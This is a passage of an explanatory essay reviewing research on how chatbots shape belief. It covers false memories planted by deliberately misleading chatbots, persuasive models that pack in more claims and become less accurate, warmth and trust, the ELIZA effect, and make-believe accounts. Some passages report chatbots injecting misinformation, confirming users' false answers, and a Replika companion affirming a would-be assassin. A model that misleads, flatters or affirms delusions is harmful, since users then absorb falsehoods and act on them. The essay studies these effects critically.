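People can also absorb false details from a chatbot without noticing, and later remember them as part of something they read elsewhere. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested this with 180 participants in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025). *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom, and then did a short unrelated task. One group then did nothing further, two groups read a language model's summary of the article,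 and two discussed the article with a chatbot running on the same model. In each pair of groups, one received an honest version and the other received a version that mixed false details with true ones.

Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported remembering the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups.

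According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In both accounts, the misleading conversation distorted memory more than the misleading summary did. The same model wrote both, so fluent prose is unlikely to explain the difference.

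An earlier experiment suggests how conversation may add to the effect of fluent text. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Participants interviewed by a chatbot based on a language model formed over three times as many immediate false memories as the control group. In one exchange, the chatbot suggested that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. It then confirmed the participant's mistaken answer, repeated it and explained why it mattered. Someone reading a summary would probably see the false detail only once and would not be praised for remembering it.

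These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot can plant false memories when researchers instruct it to mislead, but they do not show how often ordinary chatbot errors have this effect. Participants in *Slip Through the Chat* answered straight away, could not check other sources, and were asked about an article with no personal importance to them.

### Osler's argument about hallucinating with AI

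In MIT Media Lab's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Pataranutaporn remarks more broadly that a model's hallucination "can make us hallucinate as well". *Hallucinating with AI* by the philosopher Osler (2025), published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, develops a similar idea. Her argument is philosophical and draws on theories of the mind and reported cases rather than an experiment.

Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that thinking can take place partly outside the head. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in his notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. Some philosophers regard the notebook as part of Otto's memory. For Osler, how much a tool becomes part of a person's thinking depends on how often they use it, how much they trust it and how closely it is tailored to them. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot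 to help them remember, plan and describe their life may come to depend on it much as Otto depends on his notebook.

Other people can play this role too. When a long-married couple recall a holiday, each adds details and corrects the other, and their agreement makes both feel that this is how things were. Osler argues that a chatbot combines the two roles, because it stores and retrieves information like a notebook and responds like a companion. The chatbot may introduce an error that the user builds into their own account of events, or it may affirm and elaborate a false belief that the user supplies.

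Osler's main example of what she calls hallucinating "with" a chatbot is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika, that he was an assassin, and it had assured him that he was "well trained". Osler uses "hallucinate" loosely and accepts that "delusion" would often be more exact. Chail had a clinical diagnosis, but she thinks milder cases can occur in people without one, for instance when a chatbot helps someone build a distorted story about their own past.

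The case shows that a chatbot can go along with a delusion, but not that Chail would have acted differently without the chatbot. The false-memory experiments give limited support to the first half of Osler's argument, because they show that errors from a conversation can enter people's memories. However, the participants were recalling an article, so the experiments provide little evidence about people's beliefs about themselves.

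The need for the idea of distributed cognition is also debatable. A critic could say that Chail received bad testimony from a source that agreed with him, and that only his own mind was deluded. The practical worry remains either way. A spouse who shared a holiday can object that it rained all week, but a chatbot often has only what the user has told it. If it turns that material into a coherent, well-written story, the user may take the story as confirmation even though it contains no independent evidence.

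### Evidence that content persuades

Research on conspiracy theories suggests that substance matters at least as much as style. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

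*Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 participants, tested eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4 to find out what produced the change. The effect persisted when participants knew the AI was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using counterevidence. Participants who said the AI had persuaded them overwhelmingly credited its rational, evidence-based approach.

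GPT-4 presumably wrote just as smoothly in the version without evidence, where it could use any appeal except facts, but it had no measurable effect. Fluent wording alone was therefore not enough to change these beliefs. The experiment does not rule out that fluency makes evidence more convincing, because it did not test good evidence written in clumsy prose. Conspiracy believers may also argue back harder than someone who asks a chatbot for first aid advice and has no opinion to defend.

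Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI may matter little in conversations meant to reduce conspiracy beliefs. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* tested this with 955 participants, and ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations reduced these beliefs in both cases. The form of delivery may matter more. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that a five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs more than a fixed fact sheet did. The conversation may have helped by being engaging, but it also let the model respond to each person's own reasons, which a fact sheet cannot do.

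### More facts, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, also suggests that they persuade mainly through the content of what they say. In its experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group.

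The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, or to provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic one. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, so storytelling added at most that much. Stories may work poorly in politics, and instructing a model to tell one does not guarantee that users become absorbed in it. Still, the result counts against the idea that stories are a chatbot's most powerful means of persuasion.

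Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the versions they tested. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, perhaps partly because they had room for more claims.

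The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. Overall, a language model with web search rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as mostly accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to provide facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent, while the number of claims rose from under 10 per conversation to more than 25. A user would then get roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

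False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the versions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing the errors as a by-product of including so much information.

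This result qualifies the claim that content persuades. Participants responded to the amount of apparent evidence and showed no sign of discounting the false part. The study measured political opinions, so it does not show which individual claims people believed. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It reports a randomised trial in which misleading explanations from an AI made people believe false information more than they did without AI.

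A chatbot could make the advice about coughing more convincing in the same way, by adding that hospital staff sometimes coach patients to cough. This is true and sounds like evidence, but only a user who knew the circumstances in which staff do this would see why it does not support coughing through a heart attack at home.

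## How warmth and empathy lead users to infer honesty

A user who cannot check the advice about coughing can still consider whether the speaker is likely to know the answer and give it honestly. Between people, warmth is mainly a sign of honesty, because someone who wishes the listener well has less reason to mislead them. If users reason the same way about a chatbot, "I'm so sorry about your dad" could make the advice that follows seem more honest.

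### How people guard against being misled

Epistemic vigilance is the set of checks people make on what they are told and who is telling them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication might not have stayed worthwhile for humans without it. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect on their listeners, and a falsehood may do that just as well. They consider speakers' interests and honesty a bigger problem than their competence, because other people are mistaken no more often than the listener is. That ranking fits chatbots less well, because a language model can produce many falsehoods without any wish to deceive. A user who looks mainly for bad motives may therefore miss those falsehoods.

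People can trust others and still be vigilant. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to collide with them, but they also watch where everyone is going, and they pay more attention when somebody looks distracted or aggressive.

Psychologists disagree about whether people believe a claim first and check it afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that acceptance is automatic. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In later experiments with statements such as "Patrick is a good father", which would matter if false, the effect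 disappeared. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may assess whether a speaker is trustworthy while working out what the speaker means.

On this account, someone who asks what to do during a heart attack is already checking the answer as they read it, because it matters to them. They could still be misled if they rely on cues that are informative in people but not in chatbots.

### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

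Research on trust in experts often divides trustworthiness into three parts: expertise (knowledge of the subject), integrity (honesty and adherence to professional standards) and benevolence (goodwill towards others). Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed a questionnaire to measure all three. In their first study, 237 people read a blog post in which an invented scientist described testing a drug meant to improve mental performance. Readers knew little about him beyond his name, a blurred photograph and his institution. They rated him on pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "dishonest".

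The ratings fell into three groups that matched the three parts, but some parts were more closely related than others. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Ratings compared | Correlation | Correlation with the third part held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and benevolence | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Expertise and integrity | 0.51 | 0.35 |
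| Expertise and benevolence | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Readers who thought the scientist meant well usually thought he was honest too. Once the researchers controlled for how honest he seemed, these readers were only slightly more likely to think he knew his subject. If a chatbot's warmth affects trust in the same way, it probably does so by suggesting goodwill, from which users then infer honesty.

The correlation is only indirect evidence about warmth, because it does not show that seeming kind made the scientist seem honest. The benevolence ratings came from the words "moral", "ethical", "responsible" and "considerate". Only "considerate" is close to warmth, and "moral" overlaps in meaning with "honest". Friendliness alone might correlate less strongly with perceived honesty.

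### Why concern is evidence in a person

The philosopher Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, imagines a driver whose car breaks down on a deserted road. One stranger smiles warmly and asks with concern how he can help. Another offers the same help with a blank face and a flat voice. Most people would probably trust the first stranger more, and Masotti thinks this is reasonable. Compassion normally involves wanting to relieve someone's suffering, so a person who shows it will probably try harder to help, though his compassion is little evidence that he can repair a car.

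Concern is informative partly because it is demanding. Listening to a worried friend takes time and attention, and caring about them means sharing some of their disappointment or grief. An indifferent person can fake concern, but has to keep up the pretence and may get caught. Some people, including confidence tricksters, do this successfully, but Masotti points out that if they were the norm, nobody would base trust on displays of emotion.

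Even a friend's genuine concern is imperfect evidence of honesty, and it is weakest when the truth is unwelcome. A friend who does not want to frighten someone may say that their chest pain is probably nothing.

### Maynard's "honest non-signals"

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots can get past people's vigilance without deceiving them. A chatbot is fluent and helpful, and has no personal interest in whether the user believes it. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not carry the information they would carry in a human.

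A language model's fluency and helpfulness are both poor guides to its knowledge. A person who gives a long, considerate answer has spent time on someone else's problem, but a language model needs almost no extra computation to make a reply considerate.

Advertisers also make claims that take little effort, but people have learned to discount them because anyone can call a product the best and the advertiser plainly wants to sell it. A chatbot's reply is harder to discount because it responds to the user's own situation and resembles something a person would have put real effort into. The chatbot also has no obvious reason to mislead the user.

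Users may be less suspicious of a chatbot because they see no motive for it to deceive them. Maynard describes vigilance as looking for reasons to doubt a source rather than reasons to trust it. A user who wonders what the chatbot gains from its advice about coughing will find no motive like a sales commission or an election campaign, and may stop looking. People are reassured when a human adviser has nothing to gain from lying because most advisers also have some reason to be accurate, such as their reputation or conscience. A chatbot may have no reason to do either. The company behind it can still have its own interests, such as keeping users subscribed, and a user who considers only the chatbot's motives would miss them.

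The term fits fluency better than it fits emotional expression. A chatbot that says "I hate to think of you going through that alone" is reporting a feeling, and the report is false if it has none. Maynard calls a chatbot's warmth genuine only in the sense that developers have optimised the chatbot to give helpful, agreeable replies.

Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly. It suggests several experiments, which would support it if they found that:

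- people believe a chatbot's text more readily than equally fluent text by a person, whether or not it is accurate;
- hedges and signs of hesitation reduce the credibility that a chatbot gains from fluency;
- users judge a chatbot's reliability better when it states the limits of its knowledge;
- users notice flattery from a chatbot less often than flattery from a person, and it changes their beliefs more.

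Maynard expects weaker effects when users have received a warning about the chatbot, know the subject, compare sources, have seen the chatbot make clear mistakes, or are consciously making an important decision. These exceptions are plausible, but they would make it easy to explain away a negative result. For example, the heart attack question is a matter of life and death, but a user who asks it out of curiosity, with no symptoms, may not treat it as an important decision.

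Maynard suggests, more speculatively, that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others. They tend to use chatbots more, may be overconfident about spotting errors, and may be better at justifying beliefs they got from a chatbot. Maynard acknowledges that their experience with chatbots could instead teach them when to be sceptical.

There is little evidence so far. Maynard cites the large study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues as suggestive, but they linked persuasion mainly to the number of factual claims, which is little help in judging the effect of warmth or apparent disinterest. Any weakness in people's vigilance may also be temporary. People learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and they may similarly learn that a chatbot's friendly manner is weak evidence of honesty.

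### The Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap

Masotti argues that people reasonably treat compassion and guilt as signs of how someone will behave, and that they carry this habit over to chatbots because they tend to anthropomorphise them. But a chatbot's displays of emotion need not be connected to what it will do, so trust based on those displays is misplaced. Masotti calls this the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap".

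To illustrate compassion, he describes Alan, who tells a chatbot called FriendGPT that he is struggling with his mental health. It replies that hearing this hurts, and promises to be there when he needs it. Alan begins to rely on it for support. A person who said this would probably really want to help, but FriendGPT's promise depends on a company that can alter the chatbot or shut it down. Users of the chatbot Replika were greatly distressed when its owner removed some of its features.

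In the example of guilt, Jason's digital companion, Sandra, says something that deeply offends him. Sandra apologises, says it feels horrible and promises not to do it again, while its avatar looks pained. Jason forgives it and expects it to do better. Guilt matters in human apologies because it suggests that the person is committed to changing. If a friend apologised in a flat voice for gossiping and showed no regret, Masotti would expect the listener to doubt the friend's promise to stop.

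A chatbot's apology for a factual mistake can also lead users to infer that it is honest. Suppose a user points out that coughing does not stop a heart attack, and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry. I feel awful about that, and I'll be more careful." The apology may influence later replies in that conversation, but it does not retrain the underlying model, so the chatbot could give the same bad advice to the next person who asks.

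Whether such trust is misplaced depends partly on what trust is. Most philosophers agree that it requires more than reliability, but they disagree about what else it requires. Some hold that a trustworthy agent must act for the right reasons. Others hold that it must recognise that someone is relying on it and treat this as a reason to act, and others that it must share the relevant values. Masotti argues that most current AI systems meet none of these three conditions.

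A user who wants correct medical advice may not need any of these, because a source can be reliable without good motives. Masotti accepts that FriendGPT might turn out to be reliable, but replies that its compassionate words would still not have been evidence that it was. This reply is the strongest part of the argument because it does not depend on a particular theory of trust.

This argument assumes that a chatbot's displays of emotion have no connection with its reliability, but developers could try to create one. Masotti considers programming artificial agents so that their apparent emotions always match how they will behave. If a chatbot sounded worried only after checking its medical advice, for example, users could learn something from its tone. He sees two practical obstacles: people in different cultures read emotions differently, so enthusiasm may reassure American users but not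 Japanese ones, and the owner could later change the system's behaviour.

The argument also assumes that people trust chatbots more when the chatbots display emotions such as compassion. Researchers can test this assumption.

### Which traits raise trust in a chatbot

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means showing understanding of another person's feelings or point of view, as in "I can see why this worries you." Affective empathy means showing that one shares their feelings, as in "It hurts me to hear this."

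The 115 participants talked to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. The researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two traits, which were warmth and competence for 58 participants and cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Every participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations of levels, for a total of more than 2,000 exchanges, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on questions such as "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

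The table shows how much the average ratings rose between the minimal and maximal versions. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures the strength of the evidence against a trait having no effect. Values above about 6 are significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Trait | Rise in trust | χ² for trust | Rise in human-likeness | χ² for human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | 290.27 | not significant | 2.92 |
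| Warmth | 0.60 | 20.25 | 1.31 | 92.14 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 27.59 | 0.37 | 10.84 |
| Affective empathy | not significant | 1.09 | 0.49 | 19.64 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, while warmth and cognitive empathy raised it modestly. Participants found a chatbot more human-like when it seemed to share their feelings, but this affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust (*p* = .579). Making a chatbot seem more like a person is therefore not enough to make people trust it. Participants also found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or lifestyle than when they discussed biology or history, but their trust in it did not differ.

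Cognitive empathy may have raised trust by making the chatbot seem better at its job. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised ratings of its competence by 0.80 points and its usefulness by 0.87, while instructing it to show affective empathy raised neither. A chatbot that understands what someone wants to know can give a more relevant answer, and that is a sensible reason to trust it more.

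The empathy ratings support this explanation, because participants did not clearly distinguish affective from cognitive empathy. The affective instruction raised ratings of how well the chatbot understood their point of view by 0.46 points, compared with 0.31 for the cognitive instruction. If seeming to understand users had been enough to create trust, the affective instruction should have increased trust as well.

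Most of the large effect of competence, 1.97 of the 2.31 points, came from the step between minimal and medium competence. People strongly distrusted a chatbot that seemed incompetent, but we cannot infer from this how they would choose between two plausible answers, one warm and one cold. The effect of warmth also levelled off, as people did not trust a chatbot with maximal warmth significantly more than one with medium warmth.

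The modest effect of warmth may come partly from traits other than friendliness. The model's instructions linked warmth with "friendliness, trustworthiness, kindness, and sincerity", so they may also have made the warmer versions sound trustworthy and sincere. Warmth also raised competence ratings by 0.40 points, so part of its effect on trust could have come from the chatbot seeming more capable.

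The results give Masotti's argument mixed support. The effect of warmth fits it, but the lack of an effect from affective empathy, the trait closest to compassion, does not. However, the experiment did not test guilt and was a poor test of compassion towards someone in distress. Only nine participants in the empathy group discussed relationships, and questions about biology or history give a chatbot little to be compassionate about. Alan's trust that a chatbot will support him may also differ from trust in its answers.

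The experiment also did not test Maynard's hypothesis directly, because it had no human speaker for comparison. He suggests that, in a person, warmth and competence together would indicate a trustworthy expert. In this experiment, the effects of the two traits on trust added up, with no sign that combining them had a further effect (*p* = .900).

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 21, and all knew they were talking to an AI. Their exchanges were short, and the instructions limited each reply to eight sentences. Kadambi and colleagues did not ask participants whether the chatbot seemed honest or measure whether they believed particular claims. The single question about trust could refer to the chatbot's honesty, its knowledge or both, and many participants probably had knowledge in mind, given how strongly competence affected their answers.

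### Human-likeness and the risk of following advice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied a decision where bad advice could cost money. Their 1,256 participants asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, then rated how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The researchers varied the adviser's picture (a computer or a photograph of a man), name (a code, such as "bot#156", or "David") and communication style. The human-like style included a friendly tone and small talk.

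Style had the clearest effect on how human the adviser seemed, raising ratings by 0.29 points out of 7. A photograph added 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. None of these features significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser.

However, participants who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.22 points more cognitive trust (in its competence) and 0.40 points more affective trust (in its goodwill). Reani and colleagues conclude that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. But they did not randomise how human-like participants found the adviser. Someone who already liked chatbots might have rated both human-likeness and trust highly, whatever the design.

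Even if the relationship is causal, the human-like style would have raised cognitive trust by only about 0.06 points (0.29 × 0.22) and affective trust by about 0.12 (0.29 × 0.40). Effects that small are easy to miss even with 1,256 people.

Each additional point of cognitive trust was associated with a fall of about 0.3 points in perceived risk. Affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and had no significant relationship with it in another. This resembles the finding that affective empathy did not raise trust, and suggests that people can feel warmly towards a chatbot without feeling safer about its advice. However, all the factors together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, and the researchers did not record whether anyone would have invested.

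Human-likeness was more weakly related to both kinds of trust among participants who said they knew more about finance. This is more consistent with Maynard's expectation that expertise protects people than with his speculation that sophistication makes them vulnerable. But the evidence is not conclusive, because participants rated their own knowledge, and those who overestimate what they know about investing may be the kind of overconfident users Maynard has in mind.

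## Knowing a chatbot is a machine while treating it as someone

Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but a warmer manner still raised their trust a little. Someone who reads "I hate to think of you going through that alone" may feel comforted while knowing that a program wrote it. People have responded to chatbots this way since the first one, and researchers disagree about why. The reason affects whether a user who treats a chatbot as a friend will also believe it as they would a friend.

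### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. In his paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains that key words in the user's sentence triggered rules for breaking it into pieces, and other rules turned the pieces into a reply. If a user typed "My mother takes care of me", ELIZA could answer "Who else in your family takes care of you" without any knowledge of what mothers do.

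ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. ELIZA's users could make the same assumption, and so credit the program with understanding it lacked.

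*Beyond humanism* (2024), a paper on relationships between people and chatbots, quotes Weizenbaum's later account of how people responded to his chatbot, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight to examine them, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. The tendency to attribute human-like knowledge and understanding to a program because of what it writes is now called the ELIZA effect.

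The stories are weak evidence of delusion. People may want privacy when they write in a diary without thinking that the diary understands them. The users who objected to the recordings also had a human reader, Weizenbaum, to worry about. Better evidence comes from his 1966 paper, where he wrote that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on communication between people and machines. Weizenbaum never used it to test whether people believed what it told them, and its DOCTOR script would have been a poor test because it mostly asked questions. But he did warn, in a passage Shrager quotes in *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, that ELIZA created an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

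### Social rules applied to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people apply social rules to computers, an approach they called "computers are social actors" (CASA). People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. In one of the group's best-known experiments, described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), students used a computer that taught them facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. They rated it 5.6 on average when they gave the rating on that computer, and 4.5 when they gave it on an identical one in another room. The students had plenty of experience with computers, but they behaved as if they were sparing the teaching computer's feelings.

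The experiment in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) comes closer to measuring acceptance. Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their importance for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer that ranked the items differently, and made a final ranking. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students moved their rankings closer to the computer's than the other students did, and thought its information was friendlier and of higher quality, although everyone received the same information. Calling the student and the computer members of the "blue team" had no effect.

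Nass and colleagues conclude that people can treat a computer as a teammate while knowing it is a machine. However, students who expected to be evaluated together with the computer also had a practical reason to take its ranking seriously, so this result is weaker evidence of a social response than the result of the politeness experiment, in which students had nothing to gain by being kind.

The politeness effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original groups, and the average rating was 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that people respond socially to machines only while the machines are new to them. The original result may also have been a fluke, given how few people took part. Alternatively, modern participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

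The failed replication is a poor guide to chatbots, because its computer called itself "this computer" and never expressed emotion. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in 2026, cites the replication but still predicts that people will respond socially to language models, because these models are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues.

### Three explanations and what they predict

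A user might know that a chatbot is a program, feel comforted when it writes "I'm so sorry about your dad", and then read its advice to cough through a heart attack. There are at least three possible explanations for the comfort, and they lead to different expectations about the advice.

Weizenbaum thought that users mistakenly believe the chatbot cares. If so, people who attribute more feeling to a chatbot should accept its claims more readily, and correcting their belief should make them more careful. Some philosophers question whether such beliefs are always mistaken. *Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments that try to debunk them. But the predictions depend only on what users believe, not on whether they are right.

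Nass and his colleagues argued that social cues from a machine trigger quick, unconscious social reactions because human brains adapted to a world in which only living creatures behaved socially. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argue that neither anthropomorphism nor a deliberate choice to be sociable can explain their findings. If they are right, a warm reply could make advice more persuasive even to someone who firmly denies that chatbots have feelings, and a notice that the chatbot is not human might do little to prevent this. Quick reactions can also count against a chatbot, as when people apply the negative machine heuristic and assume that machines are mechanical and cannot detect emotion.

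The user may also be knowingly pretending. People cry over characters in a play without believing that anyone has died. If affection for a chatbot is similar, it should have little effect on whether users accept a claim about the real world, which should depend on what they actually believe about the system, such as how much it knows.

The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* describes mixed findings on whether people respond socially to machines because they sincerely believe the machines have human traits or do so without thinking. The explanation may also vary between users, or for the same user between conversations.

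### Chatbots as fictional characters

Mallory gives the most detailed case for pretence. He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who treats fiction as a game of make-believe played with props. A prop is an object whose features help determine what the players should imagine. A child playing with a doll imagines that it is a baby, and if the doll falls, in the game the baby has fallen. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is a prop too. The program ELIZA generated text, and users imagined that a character, DOCTOR, was asking the questions.

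Mallory argues that Weizenbaum's secretary was more plausibly engaging with a fiction, and did not want a colleague to watch, than convinced that the program was an intelligent being. If she had believed that, he reasons, she would have thought that she was among the first humans to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her personal relationships. She might also have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory admits that Weizenbaum was there and he was not, and accepts that some users really are deluded.

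*Beyond humanism* also rejects the claim that users are deluded, partly because that claim presumes they are ignorant. Most companion and mental health chatbots advertise that they are artificial, and people form relationships with them anyway. The paper does not adopt the theory of make-believe but argues that Weizenbaum's reaction did not allow for the possibility that his users were curious, playing or enjoying themselves.

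In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) argued that users imagine a chatbot as having a life of its own, and considered what they imagine it doing when they are away. The philosopher Tom Roberts developed the idea further in a 2026 paper, which Neuroscience News describes in *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He points out that people can be fond of a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory or turning it off, and do not worry that it gets bored between conversations. This would be strange if they believed it had feelings, but makes sense if they are pretending.

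Some users are less relaxed. Masotti gives the example of Replika users who were upset by the loss of features. Their distress is consistent with the pretence account, because people can also grieve when a television series ends, but it would also fit a belief that Replika had feelings. It is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Pretending about the friend and acting on the advice

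People usually don't base practical decisions on a pretence. A theatregoer who sees a character collapse does not call an ambulance. But someone who treats a chatbot as a caring friend may follow its advice during a heart attack, which suggests they are doing more than pretending.

Mallory replies that people often use make-believe to learn about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners are invited to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. People also talk of asking a pocket calculator a question and getting an answer, though it understands neither. They can rely on the result because its outputs regularly match the results of arithmetic. A Ouija board also seems to answer questions, but its answers have no such connection with the facts. A chatbot may resemble the calculator on some subjects and the Ouija board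 on others.

A user can pretend that a chatbot is speaking to them and still learn something true, but this does not show that they can keep the imagined friend's kindness out of their judgement of the advice. People who compare Italy to a boot don't conclude that it is made of leather, because it is obvious that only the shape is informative. The informative part may be less obvious when a chatbot puts "I'm so sorry about your dad" and "cough hard" in the same message, although only the second is a claim about what to do in an emergency. Users who imagine a friend who would never mislead them may trust the advice partly because they trust that friend.

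Green and Brock found that stories presented as fiction can still change readers' beliefs, which suggests that a chatbot could influence users even when they know it is a machine. Roberts recognises a similar danger in chatbot characters, which "may seem friendly and convincing, even if they are unreliable". *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) agrees that the comparison with fiction is useful, but argues that it does not resolve ethical worries such as emotional dependency and exploitation.

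The theory that users are pretending the chatbot is a friend makes a clear prediction only if they keep the pretence separate from what they actually believe. Otherwise, a user who knows the friend is imaginary could still accept more of what it says.

### Presenting language models as companions

If people accept chatbots' claims because they believe chatbots have feelings, then changing that belief should change how often they follow a chatbot's answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether videos could change the belief and whether people's use of a chatbot's answers would change too. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines, one as tools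 and one as companions. All three were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers grouped capacities whose ratings tended to vary together. Their "emotional" group is broad enough to include having intentions and being self-aware.

| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other groups |
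|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but did not significantly change physiological ratings. Participants may have partly repeated what they had just heard, although the effect remained when the researchers excluded five capacities that the video had mentioned. Even after the video, the average emotional rating was near the bottom of the scale, so most participants still doubted that language models have emotional capacities.

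Participants who watched the companion video rated their trust in language models' outputs at 4.31, the lowest of the four groups, while those who watched the tool video rated it at 4.77. People apparently trusted a language model's answers more when they thought of it as a tool than when they thought of it as a companion.

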